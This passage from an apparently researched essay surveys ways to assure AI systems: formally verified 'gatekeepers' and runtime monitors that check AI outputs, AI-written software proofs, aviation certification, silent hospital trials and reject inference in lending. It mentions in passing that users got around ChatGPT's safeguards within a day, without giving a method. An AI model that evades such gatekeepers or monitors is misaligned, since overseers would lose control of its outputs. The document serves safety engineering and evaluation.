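Dalrymple and colleagues would include these assumptions in the proof as far as possible. Their proposal, guaranteed safe AI, has three parts. A world model describes mathematically how the system's outputs affect its surroundings, including what the modellers are unsure about. A safety specification defines which effects are acceptable. Within that model, a verifier then proves that the system meets the specification, or puts a sound upper bound on the probability that it fails to.

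For a self-driving car, the world model would be a set of scenarios covering the vehicle's parts, other road users, the weather and the time of day. The specification would be a "rulebook" that ranks rules by priority, with a smaller set of core rules for a backup system. Dalrymple and colleagues grade verifiers on a scale from 0 (no quantitative guarantee) to 10 (a proof short enough for a person to check). Only levels 8 to 10 provide the strong guarantees they want, and standardised test suites and most automated searches for failures fall below level 8.

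Dalrymple and colleagues start their case from the weakness of testing. OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT for months before release, and users got around its safeguards within a day. They also compare AI to bridge building. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within a decade, while the rate is now below 0.4% per decade, which they attribute to better theory.

In a regulated market, the better argument for formal verification is that it makes safety claims easier to inspect. Any claim that a product is safe relies on assumptions about the world. A test report leaves many of them unstated, while the world model behind a proof would put them in writing, so an authority could ask, for example, why the maker assumed dry roads. Parties who do not trust each other could also check the same proof independently.

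### Objections and replies

Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who maintains a widely used software-testing library, disputes these claims in a talk, *Formal Verification is Overrated*. He argues that even a model with a few billion parameters is far too large to verify usefully, and that proofs that treat floating-point numbers as exact can be irrelevant to the real program. The GPT-2 results support his point about scale, but the proposal does not require a proof about the network itself. In a comment on Ammann's *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, one of the 2024 paper's authors describes a "gatekeeper" between the AI and the world. The AI may compute its answer in any way, but it must supply a proof that the answer meets the specification. The gatekeeper checks the proof, which is much easier than finding one, and blocks the answer if the proof fails.

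Hatfield-Dodds's other objection, which is harder to answer, is that a world model only moves the problem, because someone must still show that the model matches reality. He would rather spend the time asking directly what could go wrong. Ammann, a co-author of the 2024 paper, replies that the model has to be sound but not exact. A model that puts a temperature somewhere below 50 degrees can be correct without predicting the exact temperature, and if the system is safe at every value below 50, the guarantee holds.

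Whether this works depends on how wide the bounds must be. If someone is on the pavement two metres from the car's path, a sound model has to allow for them running into the road at 3 metres per second, so they could reach the car's path in 0.67 seconds. With a reaction time of 0.3 seconds and good brakes, the car can stop in that time only if it is doing 11 km/h or less. It would have to slow to that speed for every pedestrian this close. If the engineer assumes that people on pavements usually stay there, the car can go faster, but the guarantee then depends on how people behave. One commenter on Ammann's post called it "risible" to claim that sound models could be precise enough to be useful. That criticism fits the pavement example but is too sweeping for a stationary obstacle or an electricity grid.

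Defining harm is just as difficult. Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro proposed that DNA synthesis machines should require a proof that their products are safe for humans. Hatfield-Dodds says this would take about a thousand years of progress in microbiology. Ammann suggests requiring only a proof that none of a virus's proteins can get it into a human cell, and accepts that this would also block some useful gene therapies. In the comments, the gatekeeper's proponent suggests that the machine should make nothing outside an approved list. This rule is easy to state and check, but a biosafety board would have to decide what goes on the list, and the proof would not cover that decision.

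Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge that a robust definition of harmful advice from a chatbot would need a very detailed model of the world, since the same advice can help one person and injure another. If a system optimises for a measurable substitute, that substitute may stop tracking harm. Ammann does not think the approach suits chatbots or other problems that depend heavily on what individuals do. She recommends it for electricity grids and supply chains, where the science is better understood. Critical infrastructure is therefore a plausible candidate among the high-risk uses in Annex III, while hiring and credit scoring are poor ones.

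### What the British programme has done so far

The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) has funded Safeguarded AI, a programme to develop this approach, since mid-2024. The programme originally aimed to build support for gatekeepers by demonstrating that AI could control safety-critical systems under mathematical guarantees. In November 2025 the agency cancelled a competition for a team to train specialised AI for the purpose. Dalrymple, then the programme's director, wrote in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that he expected general models to acquire most of the necessary abilities anyway. He proposed a formally verified firewall as the first demonstration.

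Ammann, his successor, set out the current plan in *Safeguarded AI* in May 2026. It moves £18 million from that competition to open-source tools for modelling and proof. Applications will start with cybersecurity and extend to the control of physical systems as the tools mature. Ammann writes that international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely. The document mostly describes plans and reports few results. The programme runs until the end of 2027, so it could still produce a convincing physical example, but its priorities suggest that proofs about software are closer to practical use than proofs about roads or people.

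### What is easier to prove

A provider can often leave the model unverified and prove something about the ordinary software around it. The hiring company could prove that its program never sends a rejection letter unless a recruiter has approved it. The proof requires analysing the code that sends letters and checks permissions, and it holds whatever the language model writes. It would not show that the recruiter read the CV before approving the rejection.

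The company could also add a plain text search for registration numbers. If the search finds a number in the nursing register's format and the model records no registration, the program sends the CV to a person. An engineer can prove that the program does this every time, which removes one kind of failure completely. The company would still need the sampling test for scanned pages that the search cannot read.

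A runtime monitor is a small program that checks conditions while a system operates and hands control to a simpler backup when they approach a limit. Ammann describes a version called the black-box simplex architecture. The designer proves only that the monitor always hands over control in time for the backup to recover, not that the main controller is safe.

In the braking example, the main controller is a neural network that drives the car, and the backup cuts the power and brakes fully. The monitor checks the distance to a stationary obstacle ten times a second:

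1. At 50 km/h, the monitor assumes that the network might accelerate as hard as possible until the next check. The car would then travel 1.4 metres and reach 51 km/h.
2. From 51 km/h, the backup needs 16.8 metres to stop.
3. If the obstacle is at least 18.3 metres away, the network may continue, because the backup could still stop the car at the next check.
4. If it is closer, the backup takes over at once.

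If the car can stop in time at one check, it can stop in time at the next, and so on for the whole journey. The proof takes a few lines of arithmetic and uses no facts about the network, which could have a billion parameters.

A system with a proof of safety still needs a correct distance and a realistic figure for braking performance. A second monitor can check some of these assumptions and, for instance, switch to a lower speed limit when the wheels start to slip. The guarantee applies to the model of the world, and the monitor checks for signs that the model no longer fits. This answers critics who have asked why a system with a guarantee would need monitoring at all. Detecting slower changes across many cases is a separate task for monitoring after release.

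The fallback must itself be safe. Dalrymple and colleagues note that nobody can simply switch off the controller of a moving car. For the hiring tool, the fallback is a recruiter, who needs enough time to review the applications. If the monitor sends 10% of 10,000 monthly applications to recruiters who spend three minutes on each, the reviews take 50 hours a month. The fallback works only if the employer has budgeted for those hours.

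### Software proofs written by AI

Proofs about ordinary software used to be too expensive for most companies. Verifying the seL4 operating-system kernel, the best-known example, took about 20 person-years. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes how the company and its partner Theorem used the language model Claude to prove security properties of 123 open-source libraries. Smith's *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs* (2026) reports that the libraries came from OSS-Fuzz, a Google project that tests open-source code by running it on huge numbers of generated inputs and watching for crashes.

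The team used those existing tests as a source of specifications, turning a test that tries many inputs into a theorem about all inputs up to a set size. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), the proofs establish that each of 239 test programs exits normally, without a crash, a memory error or a failed internal check, on every input under 64 megabytes.

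A program with 18,000 machine instructions needed about 600,000 lines of proof, according to the Russian technology site OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026). A proof checker called Rocq checks these lines, so nobody has to read them. Claude also found and fixed hundreds of bugs, and these fixes may be as useful to users as the theorems. Earlier tests had missed the bugs, which included a vulnerability in libexpat, a common library for reading XML files.

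The guarantees apply to a mathematical model of Linux and to code compiled for RISC-V, a processor design that is easier to model than the x86 chips in most servers. The same library compiled for x86 is a different sequence of instructions, so it needs another proof. *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) reports what the security company Zellic believes is the first published machine-checked proof covering a complete Linux process on an x86 chip.

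"Does not crash" is also a modest requirement. Suppose the hiring tool uses a verified library to open CVs. No file under 64 megabytes can crash the library, which matters because an attacker could submit a malicious CV. But the theorem would still hold if the library dropped the page with the nursing registration and exited normally. A stronger proof needs a fuller specification. Claude could prove that the Linux kernel's version of zlib, a compression program, follows its published standard because engineers had written that standard in 1996.

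No such document defines a suitable nurse or a pedestrian in the rain. Developers use machine learning for these tasks largely because they cannot write down the rule, so making proofs easier to produce does not supply the missing specification. Tolmach and Klaus (2026), in *The proof is in the spec*, argue that as AI takes over proving, the hard part becomes getting the specifications, models and assumptions right. They work for a company that sells help with this, but Ammann reaches the same conclusion and wants tools that help people audit those parts. Keles (2026), in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, is optimistic about the technology but warns that formally verified systems can still have bugs. An authority that receives a proof should therefore spend most of its time checking the statement of the theorem.

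### Where aviation accepts proofs

Aviation regulators are trying to fit proofs about neural networks into a larger body of evidence. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) published its first guidance for machine learning, which it calls a concept paper, in 2021 and extended it in March 2024 to systems that work more closely with people. Its central idea is learning assurance, the counterpart of development assurance for ordinary software. The applicant has to show that it controlled the data, the training and the testing that produced the model.

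EASA's *IPC Project ForMuLA* presents joint work with the manufacturer Collins Aerospace on using formal methods in learning assurance, particularly for neural networks. EASA later said the project had identified formal methods as "efficient means to meet certification objectives" set out in the concept paper. An applicant could therefore offer a proof towards a particular objective, such as the stability of a network's output, but the proof would not certify the aircraft.

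The remaining objectives need other evidence. A separate two-year research project for EASA studied whether the data represent the intended use, whether performance carries over to new data, and whether the model and its training are robust. Verifiers mainly help with robustness. The concept paper also covers explainability and an ethics-based assessment. *Formulating a Learning Assurance-Based Framework for AI-Based Systems in Aviation* (Werner, Christensen and colleagues, 2026) describes defining the operating conditions as central to learning assurance. The applicant has to define how people will use the system, where it will operate and, more narrowly, the conditions in which the AI component must work. For the emergency brake, such a definition would have exposed the assumption about dry roads.

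The industry standard for developing and assuring aircraft systems that use machine learning is late. EUROCAE and SAE International, the European and American standards bodies, formed a joint committee in 2019 to write it. In August 2025, their *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025) gave June 2026 as the target for publication. In June 2026, ELISA (2026), a project on the use of Linux in safety-critical systems, listed publication for the end of the year. The committee has considered formal methods, and EUROCAE's *AI in Aviation* (2025) introduces a discussion of them and of the link to the existing guidelines for assessing the safety of a whole aircraft.

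EASA was still developing its own guidelines when Werner and colleagues wrote in February 2026, and its approach differs from the FAA's. *Finding Common Ground For Airborne Machine Learning Certification* (2025) compares the two approaches and recommends ways to harmonise them or, where that fails, to let them coexist. A manufacturer that wants to sell in both markets may therefore have to use the same proof in two different arguments.

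Under the European approach, the maker of ACAS Xu could submit the 139 proofs about its collision-avoidance networks as evidence for some objectives. It would also have to define the airspace and the types of encounter it expects, show that its data represent them, and test the networks with real sensors and aircraft. It would have to explain the 47 counterexamples, perhaps by proving that a monitor overrides the network in those conditions.

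## Running a system in shadow mode before release

The proofs in the braking example assume that the distance reading is right and that the other components respond in time. A provider can check many such assumptions before release by running the finished system in shadow mode. According to *Artificial Intelligence, in context* (McCradden, London and colleagues, 2025), such a silent trial can also help a hospital choose risk thresholds and check that the system fits into daily work. Hospitals have published detailed accounts of these trials, including one in which a model with excellent test results was useless on live images.

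### The procedure

Suppose the hospital group tries out the hiring tool on applications for nursing posts while its recruiters go on reading every CV themselves. The trial has eight steps:

1. Freeze the version named in the claim. If the prompts or the general-purpose model change halfway, the results describe two different systems.
2. Set the pass limit and the duration. For the 0.5% limit on missed nursing registrations, the provider could plan 3,640 applications and allow 11 failures, as calculated earlier. If 910 suitable applications arrive each month, the trial takes four months.
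3. Connect the tool to live inputs. It should receive each application from the same source, in the same format and at the same moment as it would after release. A tidy export made a week later would hide missing attachments and late files.
4. Hide the outputs from everyone who makes decisions. A recruiter who sees the ranking may shortlist the people at the top, and the tool would then seem to have predicted the shortlist well.
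5. Log missing data, delays and crashes. An application that the tool could not open counts as a failure. Otherwise the tool would look better for skipping the difficult ones.
6. Obtain the correct answers independently. A reviewer checks each CV for a valid registration without knowing what the tool recorded.
7. Examine subgroups, such as applicants who trained abroad or who sent scanned CVs.
8. Release the tool, repair it or stop.

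The last step is easy to skip when a company has already announced a launch date. *Implementing Artificial Intelligence in Daily Clinical Practice* therefore makes deciding whether to expand, revise or stop a separate stage, and requires evidence of safety, benefit and fit with the workflow that meets what the hospital specified beforehand. The log in step 5 can also include cases the system wasn't designed for. *Artificial Intelligence for Precision Antiarrhythmic Drug Therapy in Atrial Fibrillation* recommends counting how often a model encounters patients of this kind. If 15% of applications were for midwifery posts, the provider would have to widen its claim or keep those applications away from the tool.

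### How shadow mode differs from other tests

| Test | Cases | Does anyone act on the outputs? | Main question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test on old data | Stored cases with known outcomes | No | Can the model do the task? |
| Shadow mode | Live cases as they arrive | No | Does the whole system work in this setting? |
| Limited release | Live cases in a few teams or places | Yes | Can staff use it safely? |
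| Randomised trial | Live cases, divided by chance into groups with and without the system | Yes, in one group | Do people fare better with the system? |

Old data can mislead because somebody has usually cleaned and completed them. For example, a laboratory result dated Monday may not have reached the database until Tuesday, so a model tested on the stored record would have the result a day earlier than a live system could. Randomised trials answer the most important question but are expensive. *AI as an intervention* recommends silent trials as one way to choose and improve a model before paying for a randomised trial.

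St. Michael's Hospital in Toronto went through several of these stages with CHARTwatch, software that warns staff when a patient on the general medicine ward is likely to die or need intensive care. In *From compute to care*, Pou-Prom, Murray and colleagues (2022) describe developing the model on records from 2011 to 2019 and running it silently from November 2019. In August 2020 they switched on the alerts for two of the ward's seven medical teams. The other teams, the nurses and the palliative care staff followed in stages, and the system was fully running by 20 October.

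### A kidney model that flagged every scan

The Hospital for Sick Children, also in Toronto, treats infants with hydronephrosis, a swelling of the kidney caused by urine not draining properly. Most cases resolve on their own, but some need surgery. Doctors usually repeat ultrasound scans every three to six months for several years, and sometimes order invasive tests that are painful and expose the child to radiation. Researchers at the hospital built a model that estimates from an early ultrasound whether a kidney is obstructed, which they defined as eventually needing surgery.

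In *The silent trial*, Kwong, Erdman and colleagues (2022) first tested the model on a random fifth of their 1,643 stored scans from 294 children, where it reached an AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) of 0.90. AUROC is the chance that the model scores a randomly chosen obstructed kidney higher than a randomly chosen unobstructed one. For example, if two obstructed kidneys score 0.9 and 0.4, and three unobstructed ones score 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, the obstructed kidney scores higher in five of the six possible pairs, so the AUROC is 5/6, or 0.83. A perfect model has an AUROC of 1, while a model that scores kidneys at random, or gives them all the same score, gets 0.5.

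From August to December 2020, the clinic treated children as usual while a separate research team ran the model on the scans from each visit and recorded its predictions, which the surgeons never saw. This protected the patients. It also kept the predictions from influencing the outcomes used to check them, because surgeons might otherwise have operated more readily on children the model had flagged.

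The trial produced 523 scans from 150 children, and the AUROC fell to 0.50. At the cut-off the researchers had chosen, the model flagged every scan, including all 387 scans of unobstructed kidneys. The AUROC's confidence interval runs from 0.50 to 0.50, which suggests the model gave nearly every scan the same score.

The team suspected three causes. The children in the trial were younger, averaging 35 weeks compared with 61. The right kidney accounted for 42% of the obstructed scans, up from 36%. The images also looked different, even after the same cropping and brightness adjustment. Giving the model each child's age and the side of the kidney raised the AUROC only to 0.51. Setting all the ages to zero gave 0.57, and doing the same for the side gave 0.54.

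The main cause was the file format. The researchers had trained the model on processed images in JPEG format, which discards some detail to save space, but the trial used PNG files, which keep every pixel value. When they converted the new images to JPEG, the AUROC rose to 0.85. The version without the child's age and side reached 0.84, so those two inputs made little difference.

| Test | AUROC | Obstructed scans flagged | Unobstructed scans left unflagged |
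|---|---|---|---|
| Old data | 0.90 | 92% | 69% |
| First silent trial, original model | 0.50 | 100% | 0% |
| First silent trial, with age and side | 0.51 | 100% | 0% |
| First silent trial, with age and side, images matched | 0.85 | 98% | 32% |
| Second silent trial, retrained, with age and side | 0.91 | 97% | 54% |
| Second silent trial, retrained, images only | 0.92 | 99% | 52% |

A robustness proof or a test with random noise would probably have missed this fault unless someone had included the file format among the alterations. The fault was also unusually obvious. Even in an ordinary release, doctors would soon have noticed that the model flagged every child, though perhaps not before some children had undergone unnecessary tests.

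### Why a repair needs fresh data

The 0.85 is not a fair estimate of the repaired model's performance on new patients. Kwong and colleagues tried several changes on the same 523 scans and kept the one that worked. With enough attempts, a useless change can appear to help by chance. If a provider tests five repaired versions of the hiring tool, each with a 5% chance of passing by luck, the chance that at least one passes can be as high as 25%. The team also added the first trial's scans to the training data, and a model's results on cases it has learned from are a poor guide to its performance on new ones.

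They therefore collected 711 more scans from 202 children. The retrained model reached an AUROC of 0.91 with age and side, and 0.92 from the images alone. The paper's abstract calls the performance robust across two independent silent trials, but only the second was independent of the repair. Independence also fails if the same child appears in both the old data and the new. Two-thirds of the scans in the second trial were follow-ups, so anyone who repeats this procedure should make sure there is no such overlap.

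The AUROC of 0.91 was slightly higher than the original 0.90, but the model also flagged a larger share of unobstructed scans. With age and side included, it flagged about 73 of the 75 obstructed scans and about 293 of the 636 unobstructed ones, so only one alarm in five was right. It left 54% of the unobstructed scans unflagged, compared with 69% on the old data, partly because the researchers had set the cut-off to catch 90% of obstructions and it caught 97%. They could raise the cut-off to reduce the false alarms, but they would then need another set of fresh scans to confirm the new setting.

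Kwong and colleagues also checked the results by sex, affected kidney, ultrasound machine and postal code, and concluded that every group would benefit safely. Some of these checks relied on very few obstructed scans. The model flagged all six obstructed scans of girls, and the paper gives the confidence interval as 100% to 100%. Six out of six is compatible with a true detection rate as low as 61%, or lower if some of the scans show the same child. Only one obstructed scan came from a child with both kidneys affected. The researchers also say that the model correctly left more than half of the unobstructed scans unflagged in every group, but their table gives 48% for children whose left kidney was affected.

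The hospital learned things from the trial that it could not have learned from old scans. Untrained users could obtain a prediction in less than a minute. Of 44 patients and families who answered a questionnaire, 68% supported the use of AI in their care, while some of the others worried that it would replace contact with the doctor. The questionnaire had not been validated, but the team learned from the answers what it would have to explain to patients and families.

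### The clinical trial that followed

A silent trial cannot show what doctors will do with a prediction, so the hospital has planned a further study. Syfrah's *NCT07581223* (2026), a copy of its registry entry, describes a study of 322 children up to two years old. A clinician first writes a care plan without the model, then sees its prediction and may change the plan. A second clinician, who does not know whether the plan changed, makes the final decision. The main measure is how often the first clinician changes the plan. In May 2026 the study was not yet recruiting and was planned to run from 1 August 2026 to 31 January 2027.

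This design falls between shadow mode and a limited release. All the children are in one group, so it is not a randomised trial and will not establish whether they fare better with the model. The model is also less separated from the patient than in a silent trial, because the second clinician discusses the first one's plan, which the model may have influenced. The researchers will measure how often the first clinician agrees with the expert decision, which should help distinguish useful changes from harmful ones.

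### Choosing the pass limit beforehand

Most faults are less obvious than a model that flags everything, and in those cases whether the model passes depends on what the team had agreed to accept. In *Clinically-applicable prediction of hospital stay and patient similarity retrieval in paediatric cardiology*, Rigny, Biggart and colleagues (2026) describe a model they built for Great Ormond Street Hospital in London. It uses the first day's records to predict whether a child with a heart condition will stay for one to three days or for longer, which could help staff plan beds. The model was right 88% of the time on old data, but 77.6% of the time when the researchers later ran it silently on 1,052 admissions from January to June 2024.

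They describe this as consistent with the earlier test, but the model made about 236 mistakes, when 88% accuracy would have meant about 126. A change in the patients explains little of the difference. Long stays made up 73% of the old test set, and the reported figures imply roughly 63% in the silent trial. If the model had kept its old accuracy for each kind of stay, this change would have lowered its overall accuracy by only about one percentage point. The model got worse at recognising both kinds, with the share it identified falling from 91% to 82% for long stays and from 79% to 70% for short stays.

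The model may still be useful, since always predicting a long stay would have been right only about 63% of the time. A hospital could reasonably accept 77.6% accuracy for planning beds. But if it had written down a minimum of 85% beforehand, it would have had to investigate and could not have simply called the result "consistent".

Clinicians at St. Michael's had said they would accept two false alerts for every true one. The CHARTwatch team chose a cut-off that should have done better, with 40% of alerts correct. In the silent data, only 30.6% were correct, or 2.3 false alerts for each true one. After release, 27.2% were correct, or 2.7 false alerts for each true one. The silent trial had therefore forecast live performance fairly well. The AUROC was also similar, at 0.79 in silent mode and 0.76 during the first 19 months of use.

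The team found other problems that could not have been identified from accuracy figures. Database connections were unreliable for nurses' notes and medication records, so Pou-Prom and colleagues removed both from the model, without any loss of performance. The hospital also switched to a more sensitive test for troponin, a protein that indicates heart damage, and the team had to rescale the values. They had planned four months of silent running and added six when the pandemic changed the ward's layout and the teams who worked there. They know of no established way to decide how long a silent run should last, but suggest that it depends on how common the outcome is, how accurate the model must be, how many hospital systems supply the data and whether any of them are due for an update. A provider of the hiring tool could find that four months gives enough CVs but misses the annual intake of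 newly qualified nurses.

### When no record contains the answer

The hospital's records eventually showed which of the kidney model's patients had an operation, but some predictions can't be checked against a recorded outcome. Tonekaboni, Morgenshtern and colleagues (2022), in *How to validate Machine Learning Models Prior to Deployment*, planned a silent trial of a model that estimates the risk that a child in a 42-bed intensive care unit will deteriorate. They had trained it to predict cardiac arrests, but a child can deteriorate in many other ways, and nobody records "deterioration" itself.

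Their protocol collects the answers at the bedside. Medical trainees who are not responsible for the patients' care during the study scan a code at the bed and enter their own estimate of the child's risk before the screen shows the model's estimate over time. They can then correct the model's latest value and write down why they disagree. At about 200 admissions a month, six months could cover up to 1,200 children.

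The order matters because people tend to shift their estimates towards a number they have just seen. The researchers can measure how strongly the model influences its users by comparing each trainee's estimate before and after seeing the model's. They plan to judge the model's performance against the corrected value, but the first estimate would be a safer standard because the model has not influenced it.

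Under the protocol, the trial also tests the surrounding computer system. The researchers log breakdowns and replay old signals to check that the live software produces the same results as their original program. When they tested the software that prepares the signals, half of the outputs took no more than 4.6 seconds, but one in ten took more than 64. A minute's delay could matter in intensive care, though it is harmless when processing a CV. The paper reports no results from the trial itself, so it shows what a careful silent trial can include but not how well this model works.

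### What local trials might have found about a sepsis model

Hospitals do not always test a purchased system in this way. In 2018 the American medical-records company Epic released a model that warns of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, and hundreds of US hospitals adopted it before researchers evaluated it independently. Kwong and colleagues cite a 2021 external validation, which found that the model separated patients with and without sepsis poorly and that its risk scores did not match the real risks. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports that across several external studies the model's AUROC, a measure of how well it separates the two groups, ranged from 0.47, slightly worse than guessing, to 0.83.

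With a range that wide, a hospital could not have known what to expect from any single published figure, which is the best argument for testing locally. Epic released a second version in 2022. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) compared the two versions on 227,091 patient visits at four health systems. The new version issued the alerts while the old one ran silently beside it, an arrangement any provider can use to compare versions. The old model's AUROC ranged from 0.65 to 0.84 across the health systems, and the new one's from 0.82 to 0.92.

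Even the better model needed different settings at different hospitals. To catch 60% of sepsis cases, the University of Michigan had to set the alert at a score of 14 out of 100, while Emory Healthcare in Georgia had to set it at 37. If Michigan had copied Emory's setting, it would have caught fewer cases than planned, and a silent trial would have revealed this before any patient depended on the alerts. The trial could also have shown staff how many alerts to expect. At Michigan's setting, the model flags about 188 of every 1,000 visits, and about 25 of those 188 involve sepsis.

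The timing of alerts would also have been worth checking, because the original model used antibiotic orders as an input, and a doctor who orders antibiotics often already suspects an infection. Evaluators can use a silent log to see whether an alert came before or after that order. Wong and colleagues made this comparison for the second version and found that its correct alerts came a median of 1.4 to 7.1 hours before the first sign that clinicians had recognised the problem.

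A hospital would also have had to decide which scores and cases to count. Wong and colleagues' main results count each patient once, although the model calculates a new score every 15 minutes. When they judged every score separately over the whole hospital stay, Emory's AUROC fell from 0.90 to 0.76. They also excluded patients who developed sepsis within the first hour before a blood count was available, because Epic advises against using the scores at that stage. This removed 10% to 30% of sepsis cases, depending on the health system. A hospital that wants early warnings in its emergency department should report those cases separately.

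More than 100 organisations were still using the original model in August 2025. Wong and colleagues recommend that hospitals validate even the new one locally. At the worst of the four sites, the original model gave about 13 false alarms for every correct one when set to catch 60% of cases. A silent trial could have helped some organisations avoid an alarm system this inaccurate, but it would not have shown whether the alerts save lives.

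### What silent trials usually measure

In *A scoping review of silent trials for medical artificial intelligence* (2026), Lana Tikhomirov and colleagues searched three databases for silent trials published from 2015 to 2025. They found 891 records, of which 75 met their criteria. The studies varied widely in their definition of a silent trial, their purpose and their reporting.

Nearly all of the studies reported technical measures such as AUROC or the share of alarms that were correct. Far fewer described checking the outputs against what was actually wrong with the clinic's patients, and the thoroughness of those checks varied greatly. This is a serious gap, because a reader cannot judge an AUROC without knowing where the correct answers came from. The reviewers also found relatively little about how people would use the systems, or about involving staff and patients. The kidney study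 did more than most in these areas, since it included a questionnaire and timed the software.

These trials vary because nobody has agreed on how to run them. In February, Adelaide University's *Calls for global guidelines for safer AI use in medicine* (2026) said that no formal guidelines existed. McCradden, an Adelaide researcher and co-author of the review, leads Project CANAIRI, an international collaboration that is writing guidance. It aims to cover accuracy, local fairness checks and patient involvement. In July, *Clinical AI Beyond Development* (El Arab, Mustafa and colleagues, 2026) still called the evidence from this stage "conceptually unsettled".

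### Legal status, cost and consent

Shadow testing appears to remain voluntary. McCradden told Adelaide University that she would like silent trials to become mandatory for medical AI, which implies that they generally were not in February 2026. The EU's AI Act permits testing under real-world conditions but does not require shadow mode. In 2021 the FDA and its Canadian and British counterparts published ten joint principles for machine learning in medical devices, which call for testing in clinically relevant conditions. Pou-Prom and colleagues followed all ten and considered their silent period essential, but found that none of the principles specifically mentions one. A hospital or employer can make a successful silent trial a condition of purchase without waiting for a regulator.

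Running a system in shadow mode mainly requires people's time. CHARTwatch needed weekly meetings between its developers, the hospital's IT staff and clinicians from three services. Kwong and colleagues advise that a hospital needs enough suitable patients, staff who understand AI, somewhere to store the data and a senior clinician who can obtain funding. For the hiring tool, a reviewer who spends three minutes on each of 3,640 CVs will need 182 hours. A trial also delays the benefits of a good system, which is a reason to set an end date as well as a minimum length.

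The hospitals mostly ran their trials without asking each patient for consent. In the intensive care study, the ethics board agreed to this because the trial did not alter anyone's care and the unit lacked the staff to ask every family. Great Ormond Street used anonymised records that stayed within its secure research system. *A practical guide to the implementation of AI in orthopaedic research* says that shadow-mode studies in the United States typically qualify for a faster ethics review, but that the board must decide whether the software counts as a medical device, which would add requirements.

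These exemptions depend on the outputs remaining hidden. The protocol should therefore state in advance what happens if a researcher notices that the model has flagged a patient the doctors seem to have missed. Telling the doctors could help that patient, but the case would then no longer belong in the silent results.

The hospitals' reasoning does not automatically apply to employers. A company that buys a hiring tool usually has no ethics board, and testing under the AI Act's real-world provisions generally requires the informed consent of the people involved. Even if recruiters never see the outputs, a tool that sends each CV to another company's general-purpose model gives that company the applicant's name, address and employment history, just as it would after release. The employer would need a lawful basis for sharing the data and an agreement on how long the model's supplier may keep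 it, or it could run the model on its own computers.

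## What shadow mode cannot show

Nobody acts on a system's outputs in shadow mode, so they have no effect to measure. Suppose a silent trial finds that a model would have flagged 60 of 100 deteriorating patients in time. If doctors already knew about 40 of those 60, would have responded to half of the other 20 alerts, and could have saved one in five of the patients they reached earlier, the system would have saved two lives. If they had learned to ignore the alerts because most were false, it would have saved none, but the trial's log would be the same.

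Aziz, Kacmaz and Aladwani (2026), in *Machine Learning and Deep Learning for Early Disease Detection Across Modalities*, separate four properties that people often confuse. A silent trial can measure discrimination, which is how well the scores rank patients, and calibration, which is whether, for example, 20% of the patients given a 20% risk fall ill. Clinical utility depends on the consequences of acting at a given threshold, which evaluators of a silent trial have to assume. A silent trial cannot show better patient outcomes, because that requires evidence that using the model improves care.

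The same gap exists in hiring. Suppose the hiring tool misses 15 of 3,000 nursing registrations, exactly the 0.5% limit. If recruiters still open the low-ranked CVs and notice 12 of the mistakes, three nurses lose their chance. If recruiters trust the ranking and stop reading after the first page, all 15 do. The tool's shadow results are the same in both cases, but the combined failure rate of the tool and the recruiters is 0.1% in the first and 0.5% in the second.

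### Letting people use it

An organisation can learn how people respond to a system's outputs only by showing them the outputs. A staged release starts with a few teams, which limits the harm if the system works badly and lets the organisation see who reads the outputs and who overrides them. A staged release gives weaker evidence about outcomes. If deaths fall after a hospital switches on an alarm in March, the end of the flu season may be the reason. If the hospital instead switches on the alarm ward by ward in random order, it can compare wards with and without the alarm in the same month.

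A randomised trial is the most reliable way to make that comparison, but it can require many patients. If 10% of patients die without the alarm and 9% with it, the trial needs about 13,500 patients in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. That figure applies only if patients' outcomes are independent. If the hospital randomises whole wards, it needs more patients, for the same reason that 600 CVs from 30 agencies counted as fewer than 600. If it randomises individual patients, doctors who see alerts for some may watch all of them more closely, which hides part of the alarm's effect.

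*AI as an intervention* recommends off-policy evaluation as a cheaper step before such a trial. Researchers use records of past decisions to estimate what would have happened if staff had followed the model. This requires past cases in which staff did what the model would have advised, and the estimate is unreliable if they had unrecorded reasons for doing so. The method can help a hospital choose between two models, but it is a poor substitute for the trial.

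### Loans that nobody made

Shadow mode sometimes can't show whether a prediction was right, because the live decision determines which outcomes can be observed. Suppose a lender runs a new credit model in shadow mode alongside its current one. The new model would accept 6,500 applicants. Of these, 5,600 received loans under the current model, and 280 (5%) defaulted. The current model declined the other 900, so the lender can't observe whether they would have repaid.

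Nobody knows whether the 900 would have repaid. If all of them had, the new model's default rate would be 280/6,500, or 4.3%. If all had defaulted, it would be 1,180/6,500, or 18.2%. More applications would not narrow this range if the two models kept disagreeing on the same share of them.

Lenders call the attempt to fill this gap reject inference. The table shows four approaches, with invented results for the 900.

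| Approach | What it assumes | Default rate for all 6,500 |
|---|---|---|
| Leave the 900 out | They would have defaulted as often as the 5,600 | 5.0% |
| Give more weight to accepted applicants who resemble them, 10% of whom defaulted | Among applicants who look alike on paper, the current model's decision has no further connection with repayment | 5.7% |
| Look up their other debts, on which 12% fell behind | Repayment of other debts stands in for repayment of this loan | 6.0% |
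| Lend to a random 200 of them, 30 of whom default | The 200 differ from the other 700 only by chance | 6.4% (5.7% to 7.2% with 95% confidence) |

Reweighting fails when the current model declines every applicant of a certain kind, because that leaves no similar borrowers to learn from. *Deep Generative Models for Reject Inference in Credit Scoring* (2019) also describes Heckman's method, which models acceptance and default together. This method can account for hidden reasons behind the decision, but only by assuming a particular statistical link between those reasons and default.

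Data on other debts at least describe the rejected applicants themselves. *How Costly is Noise?* (2021) used such data for US mortgages, checking whether applicants had fallen behind on any other type of credit 24 months after applying. It had this information for nearly all the rejected applicants. But a person who pays a credit card bill on time might not manage a mortgage, and a large new loan can itself cause a default. Some lenders also cannot realistically buy such data.

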